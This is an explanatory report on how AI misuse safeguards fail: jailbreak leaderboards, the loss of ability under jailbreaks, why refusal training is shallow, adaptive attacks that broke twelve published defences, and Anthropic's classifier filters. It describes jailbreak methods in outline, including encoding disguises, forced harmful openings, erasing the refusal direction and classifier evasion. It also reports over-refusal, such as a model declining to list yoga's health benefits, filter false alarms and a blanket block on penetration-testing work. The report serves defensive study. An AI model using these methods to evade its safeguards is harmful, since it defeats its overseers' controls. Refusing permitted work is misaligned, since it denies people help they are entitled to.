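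The simple average can't be calculated for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, because it would mean dividing by zero universal jailbreaks. But a failed search still limits how common they can be among the combinations. If a share *p* of random combinations were universal, the chance of finding none in 1,000 tries would be (1 − *p*)^1,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. Finding none in 1,000 tries therefore rules out a rate above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of tries. At a rate of 0.3%, an attacker would need to try about 330 combinations on average to find a universal jailbreak.

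Timm and colleagues used this rule to calculate a minimum cost of about $14,200. The real cost is higher if universal jailbreaks are rarer than the limit, and no amount of money would be enough if no combination works. They give the same minimum for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model gets this figure whether it would have failed on the next combination or would never fail, so the figure can't show which of the two strongest models is harder to break, and only a larger search could raise it.

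### What the leaderboard leaves out

The leaderboard excludes attacks that adapt to the target. Its combinations are fixed in advance, and the follow-up messages stay the same whatever the model replies. Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks for later because each needs its own expensive search, but they acknowledge that such attacks can work especially well on the most resistant models. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, says the test is deliberately not the hardest possible in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

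Even fixed attacks broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is good evidence that both were weak. The results are much weaker evidence that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would resist a skilled person who learns from each refusal. UK AISI's success against GPT-5.6 before its release is direct evidence that such people can get further than fixed attacks. The leaderboard also tested only chat, whereas a serious cyberattack may need a model to work with tools over many steps.

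FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards reflects these limits. To meet it, a developer's safeguards must prevent any known or easily found combination of the listed techniques from reliably getting help with cyberattacks or with weapons from the other four domains. A model can meet the standard and still be insecure, but failing it shows that the developer has not matched defences that competitors already use. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

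It would work reasonably well as a minimum, but it may become easier to pass without models becoming much safer. Developers can request the unredacted report and train their safeguards on the techniques it describes. A later pass might then mean less than one in July 2026, unless FAR.AI keeps adding new attacks, as it says it will.

FAR.AI also tests developers' models and reports weaknesses to them privately, so it isn't fully independent of the companies it ranks. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* describes how FAR.AI disclosed earlier findings about persuasion to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. There is no sign that this relationship led to better scores for any developer, since Google received those findings and its model still did badly.

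The four models also don't cover the whole market. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reported that attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain against DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked without changes. These rates come from a different test, so they can't be compared directly with the leaderboard's, but they show very little resistance to jailbreaks.

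Results also go out of date quickly. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, scores on its test of biological safeguards change from one day to the next, which suggests that companies adjust their systems without releasing a new model. The *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* from F5, a security company, rank Grok 4.7 third, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Grok may have become much more resistant to jailbreaks since Grok 4.5, or F5 may be measuring something different. It is hard to tell which because there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models, as *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out.

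### How much ability survives a jailbreak

FAR.AI's judges checked whether a reply was detailed and relevant, but not whether it was correct. Correctness matters here because some jailbreaks make a model less competent, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax. A model that has to decode a disguised question while playing a role may have less capacity left to answer it.

Zhu and colleagues describe an early study of the tax, in which Nikolić and colleagues (2025) tested eight attacks, mostly on versions of Llama 3.1. The tax was close to zero for some attacks but over 90% for some that use a language model to rewrite the request, such as PAIR and TAP. The high success rates of those two methods may therefore overstate how useful the resulting answers were.

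Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, repeated the measurement in May 2026 on newer models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless biology and other science questions from five benchmarks. Because the questions were harmless, the models had no reason to refuse, and any fall in the score came from the jailbreak itself. For each combination of jailbreak and benchmark, they calculated

loss = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak ÷ accuracy without it)

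To imitate an attacker seeking the best answers, the researchers used ten ways of asking and kept the best score for each. Of the 28 jailbreaks, most came from outside red-teamers who had attacked Anthropic's safeguards, and 19 disguised the text in some kind of code.

Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% at maximum thinking effort. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. The columns marked "jailbroken" show the average across all 28 jailbreaks.

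| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (hard science reasoning) | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
| WMDP Bio (mostly recall) | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| VCT (virology) | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

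Most of Opus 4.6's loss comes from one benchmark, CloningScenarios, without which the average loss would be about 3.5%. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 scored higher on all five benchmarks than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

One reason is that stronger models are better at decoding disguised text. Haiku 4.5 often failed at the decoding, before it could reason about the question, while Opus 4.5 could read some codes that Haiku couldn't.

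Jailbreaks generally reduced models' performance more on questions that needed reasoning. Across all the models, the loss averaged 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, where thinking before answering helps most, and 12.0% on WMDP Bio, where it hardly helps. But five benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in other ways. CloningScenarios, for example, has long questions, and disguising them typically added nearly 16,000 tokens. Opus 4.6's large loss on this benchmark may come from the extra length as much as from the reasoning.

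Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer got past Anthropic's current classifier when Zhu and colleagues tested each one with 25 harmful biology requests. Some complex codes evaded it for more than half the requests, but they reduced the model's ability by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that adapts to the classifier, evaded it for 92% to 100% of requests and reduced ability by less than 5%. FAR.AI left out this type of attack.

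The study is limited to Claude models and assumes that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. Every question was multiple choice, which makes losses look smaller because a model that understood nothing would still guess some answers correctly. Choosing the right step from a list is also easier than writing a whole procedure. Still, Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate how much ability jailbroken models keep, since its safeguards would be easier to defend if jailbreaks made models much less capable.

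A preliminary test with more realistic tasks found a much larger loss in performance. Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training open-ended biology tasks that required tools and delegation to other agents. Nine jailbreaks cut its scores by 40% on average. The model often stopped using the code it had been told to use, and the researchers had adapted the jailbreaks only roughly, so a skilled attacker might lose less performance. By contrast, the jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search hardly reduced GPT-5.6's performance on long cybersecurity tasks.

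Timm and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues' study as evidence that the tax "disappears" as models become more capable. That goes too far, given the 40% loss and the study's omission of Grok and Gemini. Zhu and colleagues conclude more narrowly that developers shouldn't count on a jailbreak making a model less dangerous unless they have tested that particular model, jailbreak and task.

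## Why does refusal training leave gaps?

Refusal training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, so a jailbreak only has to present a request in a form that the model doesn't refuse. In 2023 and 2024, researchers offered several explanations of why such forms are so easy to find. Later work has confirmed parts of these explanations and corrected others, but they are still incomplete. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons safeguards fail against some jailbreaks as insufficiently understood.

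### Competing objectives and narrow generalisation

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why refusal training leaves gaps. One is what they called competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims usually agree. But an attacker can write a request that sets them against each other, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing very unlikely text.

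The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model can understand requests in unusual forms that its safety training never included. It may then answer harmful requests in those forms instead of refusing them.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 attack methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests based on the developers' own red-teaming. When asked directly, GPT-4 complied with one request and Claude with none. Each model complied with every request under at least one of the attacks.

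Controlled comparisons supported the idea of competing objectives, at least for GPT-4. An attack that told GPT-4 to begin its reply with words of agreement succeeded on 22% of requests, compared with 6% when it asked for a neutral greeting instead. An attack that prohibited the usual wording of a refusal succeeded on 25%, and reversing that instruction reduced the figure to zero. Asking for an opening that agreed to the request never worked on Claude.

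The best evidence for mismatched generalisation came from requests disguised in a common computer encoding. The disguise worked for 34% of requests to GPT-4 and 38% of requests to Claude. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was protected because it mostly couldn't decode them.

Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 specifically to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack in the test failed. But Claude also refused a harmless request placed inside the same role-play, and other kinds of attacks still worked.

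This evidence is indirect, because Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect how either company had trained its model. Their strongest attacks also exploited both causes at once. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) combines techniques that a model resists one at a time, and reports support for mismatched generalisation. This kind of test can't fully separate the causes, since a combination might also succeed by increasing the conflict between objectives.

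Wei and colleagues predicted that larger models would not solve either problem, because the conflict lies in what developers train the model to do and every new ability gives safety training more to cover. Later results mostly support this prediction. Zhu and colleagues found that stronger Claude models can read disguised text that weaker ones cannot, and the UK AI Security Institute saw little sign that more capable models resist attack better.

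### Shallow safety training

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply.

They took the base versions of two small open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, and compared them with the safety-trained versions. At each position *k* in a harmful answer, they measured how much the two versions' predictions for the next token differed:

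*D*(*k*) = Σ *p*(*t*) · log[*p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*)]

Here *p*(*t*) and *q*(*t*) are the probabilities that the safety-trained model and the base model, respectively, give to token *t*, and the sum runs over every possible token. Both models receive the request and the part of the harmful answer before position *k*. If their predictions are identical, *D*(*k*) is zero. *D*(*k*) was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model continued it much as the base model would.

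Two further experiments showed how much the harmfulness of a reply depends on its opening words. The base version of Llama-2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of test requests. When Qi and colleagues started its replies with a short stock refusal, the figure fell to between 2% and 16%. They then started the safety-trained models' replies with part of a harmful answer. As that part grew longer, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

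This helps explain why several kinds of automated attack work. GCG searches for text that makes the model more likely to start its response by agreeing, and a shallowly trained model has little to stop it from continuing. Repeated sampling can also help an attacker, because the model will occasionally, by chance, start without its usual refusal.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't normally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one.

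Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical explanation. After the opening words of a refusal, even a base model can predict much of the rest. Suppose that it already gives the next token a probability above 1 − *ε*. Lyu and colleagues prove that the gradient of its next-token probabilities, which governs how much training can change them at that point, is then smaller than

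*C*√(2*ε*)

where *C* is a constant that limits how strongly the model's parameters affect its raw scores. With *ε* = 0.0002, the limit is only 0.02*C*, so training would change the later tokens very little.

Real models don't come close to that certainty. In the two Llama models that Lyu and colleagues measured, the relevant probabilities were nearer 0.5. At *ε* = 0.5 the limit is *C*, which rules out nothing. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is idealised. The theorem plausibly explains why training tends to concentrate on early tokens, but it doesn't prove that training must do so.

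More worryingly, their experiments showed that a short harmful passage inserted in the middle of a refusal could turn the rest of the reply harmful, even after many tokens of refusing. To do this, an attacker needs some control over the model's reply, which anyone running an open-weight model has. So a longer refusal isn't enough, and the model must also learn to stop producing harmful content wherever in the reply it starts.

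Several groups have since extended the effect of safety training further into the reply. Qi and colleagues trained models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages and suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly overall as a standard method. The gain was nearly as large between the 20th and 100th tokens, and the models resisted forced openings better. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports a change that lasts through the reasoning and the answer, with little effect on ordinary requests.

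Shallow training is a common result of standard methods, but developers can avoid it. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) nevertheless treats it as a known property of current models. Its method has the model assess a conversation before committing to an answer. Training has most of its effect during this assessment and around the decision, and the effect fades afterwards. Refusals no longer depend on a few stock phrases, but the model may still be vulnerable if an attacker can get it past the decision.

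Measurements like these show where training has changed a model, but not how well the model will resist an attacker who looks for a way around the change.

### The refusal direction

Other researchers looked for refusal in the model's activations. They can treat the activations for each token as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space can correspond to a concept.

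In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations for 128 harmful requests and for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. Doing this at many places in the model gave them a set of directions, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal.

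Erasing that direction made the models answer most harmful requests, with little effect on their other abilities. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues also found that the text strings produced by methods such as GCG suppress the same direction, which links this internal mechanism to a working attack.

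The strength of the effect varied. With the direction removed, three Qwen models gave harmful answers to 78% to 84% of the requests in one test. Three Llama 2 models did so for 4% to 23% of requests with their standard safety instructions and for 61% to 80% without them.

Later work has corrected the idea that a single direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They found several that controlled refusal independently, and whole regions, which they call concept cones, in which every direction controlled refusal.

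Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal and similar behaviour, such as declining a dangerous request, asking for missing information and admitting to lacking an ability. Each kind had its own direction in the model's activations, and some pairs of directions were almost unrelated. But pushing a model along any of them had nearly the same effect, making it refuse more of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal.

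Removing the direction for safety refusals nearly eliminated those refusals, but models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. This supports a weaker version of the original finding, in which refusal is more complicated than one direction but a simple change can still switch much of it off. Joad and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may differ.

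Recognising harm also seems to be separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also found that the internal signal of harm grew clearer as a harmful reply went on. This signal appeared mainly when the researchers inserted a marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and much less in the words the model was writing.

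In some jailbreaks, the model may recognize that the request is harmful without that recognition affecting what it writes. A monitor could then detect the recognition even though the model failed to refuse.

### A theoretical limit

These explanations concern current training methods, and better methods might remove the weaknesses. However, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, a long enough input can draw out any behaviour that training has made rare but not impossible.

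They treat the model's distribution over texts, *P*, as a mixture of a badly behaved part, *P*₋, and a well-behaved part, *P*₊:

*P* = *αP*₋ + (1 − *α*)*P*₊

Before any prompt, *α* is the weight of the bad part, and safety training can make it tiny. But a prompt changes the weights in the way that evidence changes a belief. After the prompt, the odds in favour of the bad part are

[*α* / (1 − *α*)] × [*P*₋(prompt) / *P*₊(prompt)]

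A prompt that the bad part is much more likely to produce than the good part therefore increases the bad part's influence. Wolf and colleagues use *β* for the minimum average amount, on a logarithmic scale, by which each new sentence from the bad part raises the odds of the bad part over the good part. If *β* is 5, a typical sentence multiplies the odds by about *e*⁵, or 148. Suppose the bad part starts with odds of one in 100 million. Four such sentences multiply the odds by nearly 500 million, which makes the bad part about five times as likely as the good part.

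The theorem states that a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/*β*) · [log(1/*α*) + log(1/*ε*) + log 4]

Each sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and 1, and the bad part's expected score is at most *γ*, a negative number. The prompt brings the whole model's expected score below *γ* + *ε*. With *α* at one in 100 million, *β* at 5 and *ε* at 0.1, the formula gives a prompt length of between four and five sentences. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only about one and a half sentences. Better training forces the attacker to write a longer prompt, but the length grows very slowly.

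How much this means for a real model depends on the assumptions.

- The model must contain a badly behaved part with some weight. Language models give almost any text at least a tiny probability, so it is hard to rule out bad behaviour completely. But a tiny chance of each bad sentence isn't the same as a coherent part of the model that behaves badly.
- The bad part must stay bad, on average, after every possible prompt. This is a strong condition, and nobody can check it for every prompt.
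- The two parts must remain distinguishable however long the text becomes. Wolf and colleagues also prove a version in which the difference shrinks slowly.
- Every sentence must have a true behaviour score. The result then concerns only the next sentence, whereas someone who wants help with a weapon needs a long and correct answer.

No one can extract the two parts from a real model, so as a substitute, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave badly and drew prompts from it. A few sentences were enough to change the behaviour of the original chat model, roughly as the theory predicted. They tested attitudes, such as disagreeableness and opposition to immigration, and not the ability to give dangerous instructions. The experiment shows that the mechanism can operate in a real model, but not that it governs every jailbreak.

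The fitted value of *β* was also about five times as large for the chat model as for the base model. Safety training might therefore make bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out, though Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture.

The theorem still applies when a provider makes some obvious additions to the model. If the provider generates *n* answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs at most (log *n*)/*β* more sentences, which is less than one sentence for 100 answers in the example above. If the provider adds a hidden safety instruction, the attacker needs a prompt that grows in proportion to the instruction's length. The theorem covers only the model and these additions, so it doesn't apply to a deployed system with separate classifiers and account checks.

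### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

The theorem depends on assumptions, but there is also direct evidence of how published defences fail. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve of them. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but had usually tested them with fixed sets of old attacks or with general search methods that took no account of the defence.

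Nasr and colleagues instead chose an attack to suit each defence. In some cases they trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning, and in others they used a language model to improve promising attempts step by step. They also held a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

| Defence | How it works | Aimed at | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
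| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety instruction | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Prompt injection | Every case tested |
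| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI | Separate detector | Prompt injection | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Separate detector | Prompt injection | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Separate detector | Prompt injection | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret task | Prompt injection | Every case tested |
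| MELON | Runs the model again with a different task | Prompt injection | 95% |

These results were sometimes very different from earlier ones. The reported attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign was 2% on a standard test. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in the same test. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it caught almost every attack, including some meant to be adaptive. By contrast, attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time even when the attacker didn't know how it worked.

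On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contest's human participants together succeeded every time.

Of the defences tested, only RPO and Circuit Breakers were meant to stop jailbreaks, and of those two, only Circuit Breakers trained the model. The study is therefore strong evidence that developers had tested defences too weakly, but more limited evidence about refusal training. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers plenty of computing power and didn't try to measure how much harder each defence made an attack, so a defence that failed 95% of the time in their tests might still stop a casual user.

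Researchers had already seen this pattern in image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input, often an image with changes too small for a person to notice, that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Since 2013 researchers have published many defences against such images, and others have regularly broken them with variations on simple, known attacks. Training on a fixed collection of altered images made classifiers resistant to little beyond that collection. They became meaningfully robust only when new, optimised attacks were generated throughout training, and even then only against the kinds of change used in training.

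The parallel is good but not exact. For images, algorithms that need little compute find attacks better than people do, so researchers can test a defence reliably. For language models, automated attacks are slower and less dependable, and skilled people still outperform them, so a defence can look strong simply because the algorithm testing it was weak. Wei and colleagues also note that an attack on an image classifier causes a mistake, whereas a jailbreak has to draw out an ability, and one technique can often work on many requests. A successful jailbreak is therefore more useful to the attacker, but it also has to achieve more.

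### Better training and its cost in wrongful refusals

Developers have responded by changing what the model learns. One approach is to train it to reason about the safety policy before answering. This should help with disguised requests, because the model can work out what the user is actually asking for before it responds.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested this expectation on four open-weight reasoning models from the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Olmo and Phi families, and found little support for it. They trained a simple probe to predict whether each model would refuse, using its activations at the first token of its reasoning, before any visible thinking. Given one request the model refused and one it complied with, the probe correctly identified which was which 84% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

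An early decision can be reasonable, since many requests are easy to judge, so Ri and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning changed the outcome. They kept the first 20% of a model's reasoning, let the model finish it in several ways, and usually got the same decision. The text often appeared to weigh both sides, but about 74% of the apparent shifts between them came when the outcome was already almost fixed.

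They then compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off. The usual decision stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests. Where it changed, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Three models became more likely to answer both kinds, and GPT-OSS became more likely to refuse both.

Existing methods for improving safety through reasoning mostly either did little or made models stricter overall, so that they gave fewer harmful answers but also refused more harmless requests. Training changed behaviour more than added instructions did, but it didn't produce more real deliberation.

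Other results support this, but with more reservations. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) switched off parts of two older models that were important for reasoning, and found that the models could still distinguish safe from unsafe requests internally. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) prompted ordinary models to reason at greater length, and they became less safe under every attack tested. But a model prompted to reason longer may behave differently from one that has learned to apply a policy. All these experiments used open models, so they don't rule out larger gains in the leading commercial ones.

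OpenAI's safe-completion training, described earlier, instead rewards the product of an answer's safety and helpfulness scores. This should reduce wrongful refusals of dual-use questions, because a general answer can still score well, but it doesn't remove the conflict that Wei and colleagues described. An answer with a safety score of 0.8 and a helpfulness score of 0.9 would earn 0.72, while a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.7 would earn 0.7. Much therefore depends on whether the grader detects dangerous answers and gives them a safety score near zero.

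There is clearer evidence that adversarial training helps. Lyu and colleagues tried inserting a harmful passage at several random points, then trained models to return to a refusal after the worst one. The models became more resistant to that attack, and the method remained competitive against forced openings and several common jailbreaks. OpenAI also used machine-written attacks to train GPT-6 Astra, which did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's cyber jailbreak tests. Testers still found new jailbreaks, as experience with image classifiers would suggest.

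Developers can also act on the model's internal representations. Wollschläger and colleagues found that, for any given rate of wrongful refusals, a model refused more harmful requests with their optimised directions than with Arditi and colleagues' method, so the trade-off can be improved. But when Joad and colleagues pushed refusal hard enough to catch nearly every harmful request, the models also refused nearly every harmless one.

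### What refusal training can achieve

Despite these gaps, refusal training stops most plainly harmful requests, and most people ask for what they want in ordinary words. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, refusals on one dangerous task went from almost none to all between two versions, without any help from classifiers.

There is also good evidence that refusal training makes jailbreaking harder. Mehrotra and colleagues' automated tool jailbroke Vicuna on nearly every request but Llama 2 on very few. Neither model had separate classifiers around it, so most of this difference probably came from training. An attacker with access to the model's parameters could narrow the gap, as GCG's developers did with Llama 2 in their own tests. The added difficulty therefore depends on the attacker's knowledge and resources, and may be large for a novice with a chat window but very small for an expert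 with the parameters.

Wolf and colleagues' theorem rules out a guarantee of safety only for models that meet its assumptions, and nobody has shown that a leading model meets them all. The stronger reason to doubt that a developer could give such a guarantee is practical, because it would require showing that the model responds safely to every possible input, and tests cover only a few. Nasr and colleagues point out that a test can fail to break a defence without proving that the defence is robust. The evidence that refusal training has improved comes from such tests, so a low attack success rate is evidence about the attacks already tried and weaker evidence about new ones.

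## What do filters, monitoring and restricted access add?

Refusal training can't cover every form a harmful request might take, so developers put other safeguards around the model. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the best documented. The company first described these filters in January 2025 and rebuilt them a year later.

### How developers train and place a classifier

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules on what the model may and may not help with. The rules on chemical weapons allow explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then wrote examples of both allowed and forbidden questions and answers. The team translated and paraphrased these examples, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks,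 and had a model invent further attacks. They also added harmless questions from contractors so that the classifiers would learn not to block ordinary questions.

With this method, a developer can respond to a new danger by rewriting the rules and generating new examples, without waiting to collect real cases of misuse. But the classifiers learn from harmful requests written by a language model, and a real attacker may write something quite different.

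Anthropic placed one classifier before the model to screen the user's message and another after it to screen the reply. The output classifier doesn't wait for the reply to finish. After each new token it estimates

*p*(the complete reply will be harmful | the tokens so far)

and the system cuts the reply off if the estimate passes a set threshold. In training, every partial reply has the same label as the complete one, so the classifier learns to recognise a harmful answer early. Users can therefore read a reply while the model writes it, though they keep whatever appeared before the cut.

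### The first tests

Anthropic first tested an early prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, of whom 183 took part actively over two months. It offered up to $15,000 for a single technique that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the attacks, and probably about 4,700. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

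One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed because a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. Even a good classifier is of little use if the system doesn't promptly stop flagged replies.

The prototype also refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic built a more practical version. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, reports a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost. They also raised the share of real traffic that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

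The 3,000 hours of testing were on the prototype, while the lower costs and the 4.4% come from the later version. People often quote these figures together.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had found something close to it. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

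Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. But a weapons programme could spend far more than a week on the problem, and wouldn't report what it found.

### A cheaper successor

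Further testing showed that because each classifier checked only one side of the conversation, a reply could look harmless by itself but be clearly dangerous when read with the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with one "exchange" classifier that examines the reply together with the request. This cut the rate of serious jailbreaks by about half but cost 50% more to run.

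To reduce computation, the system works in two stages. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because it only triggers a second check, not a refusal. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that uses activations the model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. It passed about 5.5% of real traffic to a full classifier, and the system combined the two scores with nearly equal weight.

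The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
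| Two stages | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% more computation and has a refusal rate 87% lower than the original 0.38%. The table suggests a smaller drop of about a third, because the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic when Cunningham and colleagues measured it alongside the new ones. The rest of the 87% may come from differences in thresholds and traffic samples.

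The evidence that the final system is harder to break is also weaker than it looks in the table. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on it and found one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours, and no universal one. At the older design's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

Bounty participants can also miss jailbreaks that other testers find. Those in Anthropic's programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without a probe, but experts outside the programme found one, with considerable effort and automated tools. The cost saving is much better established, and it matters for safety because a provider can afford to run a cheap filter on all its traffic.

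### Misses and false alarms

Even a very accurate filter blocks mostly innocent requests when harmful ones are rare. Suppose a provider receives 100 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter blocks 99% of the harmful ones and 0.5% of the rest. The filter blocks 990 harmful requests and misses 10, but it also blocks about 500,000 innocent ones, so only about one blocked request in 500 is harmful.

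If the filter wrongly flagged only 0.05% of innocent requests, about the rate at which Anthropic's final system refused real traffic, it would block 50,000 of them, and about one blocked request in 50 would be harmful. A provider can reduce false alarms by raising the score at which the filter blocks, but the filter then misses more harmful requests, so reducing both kinds of error requires a better classifier.

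Where to set the threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *M* the cost of missing a harmful request, and *F* the cost of blocking an innocent one. Blocking is worthwhile if

*p* · *M* > (1 − *p*) · *F*

If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the provider should block any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. The blocked requests in the first example have an average chance of 0.2%, so blocking them makes sense overall. If a miss is only 100 times as bad, the threshold rises to about 1%, and most of those blocks do more harm than good. A provider might therefore reasonably block vague questions about pathogens but not vague questions that might lead to profanity. However, nobody can measure precisely how much worse a miss is than a false alarm when the risk is a biological weapon, so the provider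 has to rely largely on judgement.

False alarms fall mostly on people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, such as virologists and security engineers, so the average rate also understates how often filters block them. A filter that blocks one request in 2,000 overall might block a toxicologist several times a day.

### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

For Fable 5, Anthropic made its safety margin, the probably innocent requests that its classifiers flag anyway, much larger than in any earlier release. The wider margin reduces the number of harmful requests the classifiers miss. Anthropic also expects it to catch minor jailbreaks that would otherwise get just past the filter.

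The classifiers also block some everyday professional work that falls well beyond the margin. Anthropic classes penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems, as "high-risk dual use", along with writing exploits. It intends to block this whole category in Fable 5 until it has better ways to restrict such work to people it can trust.

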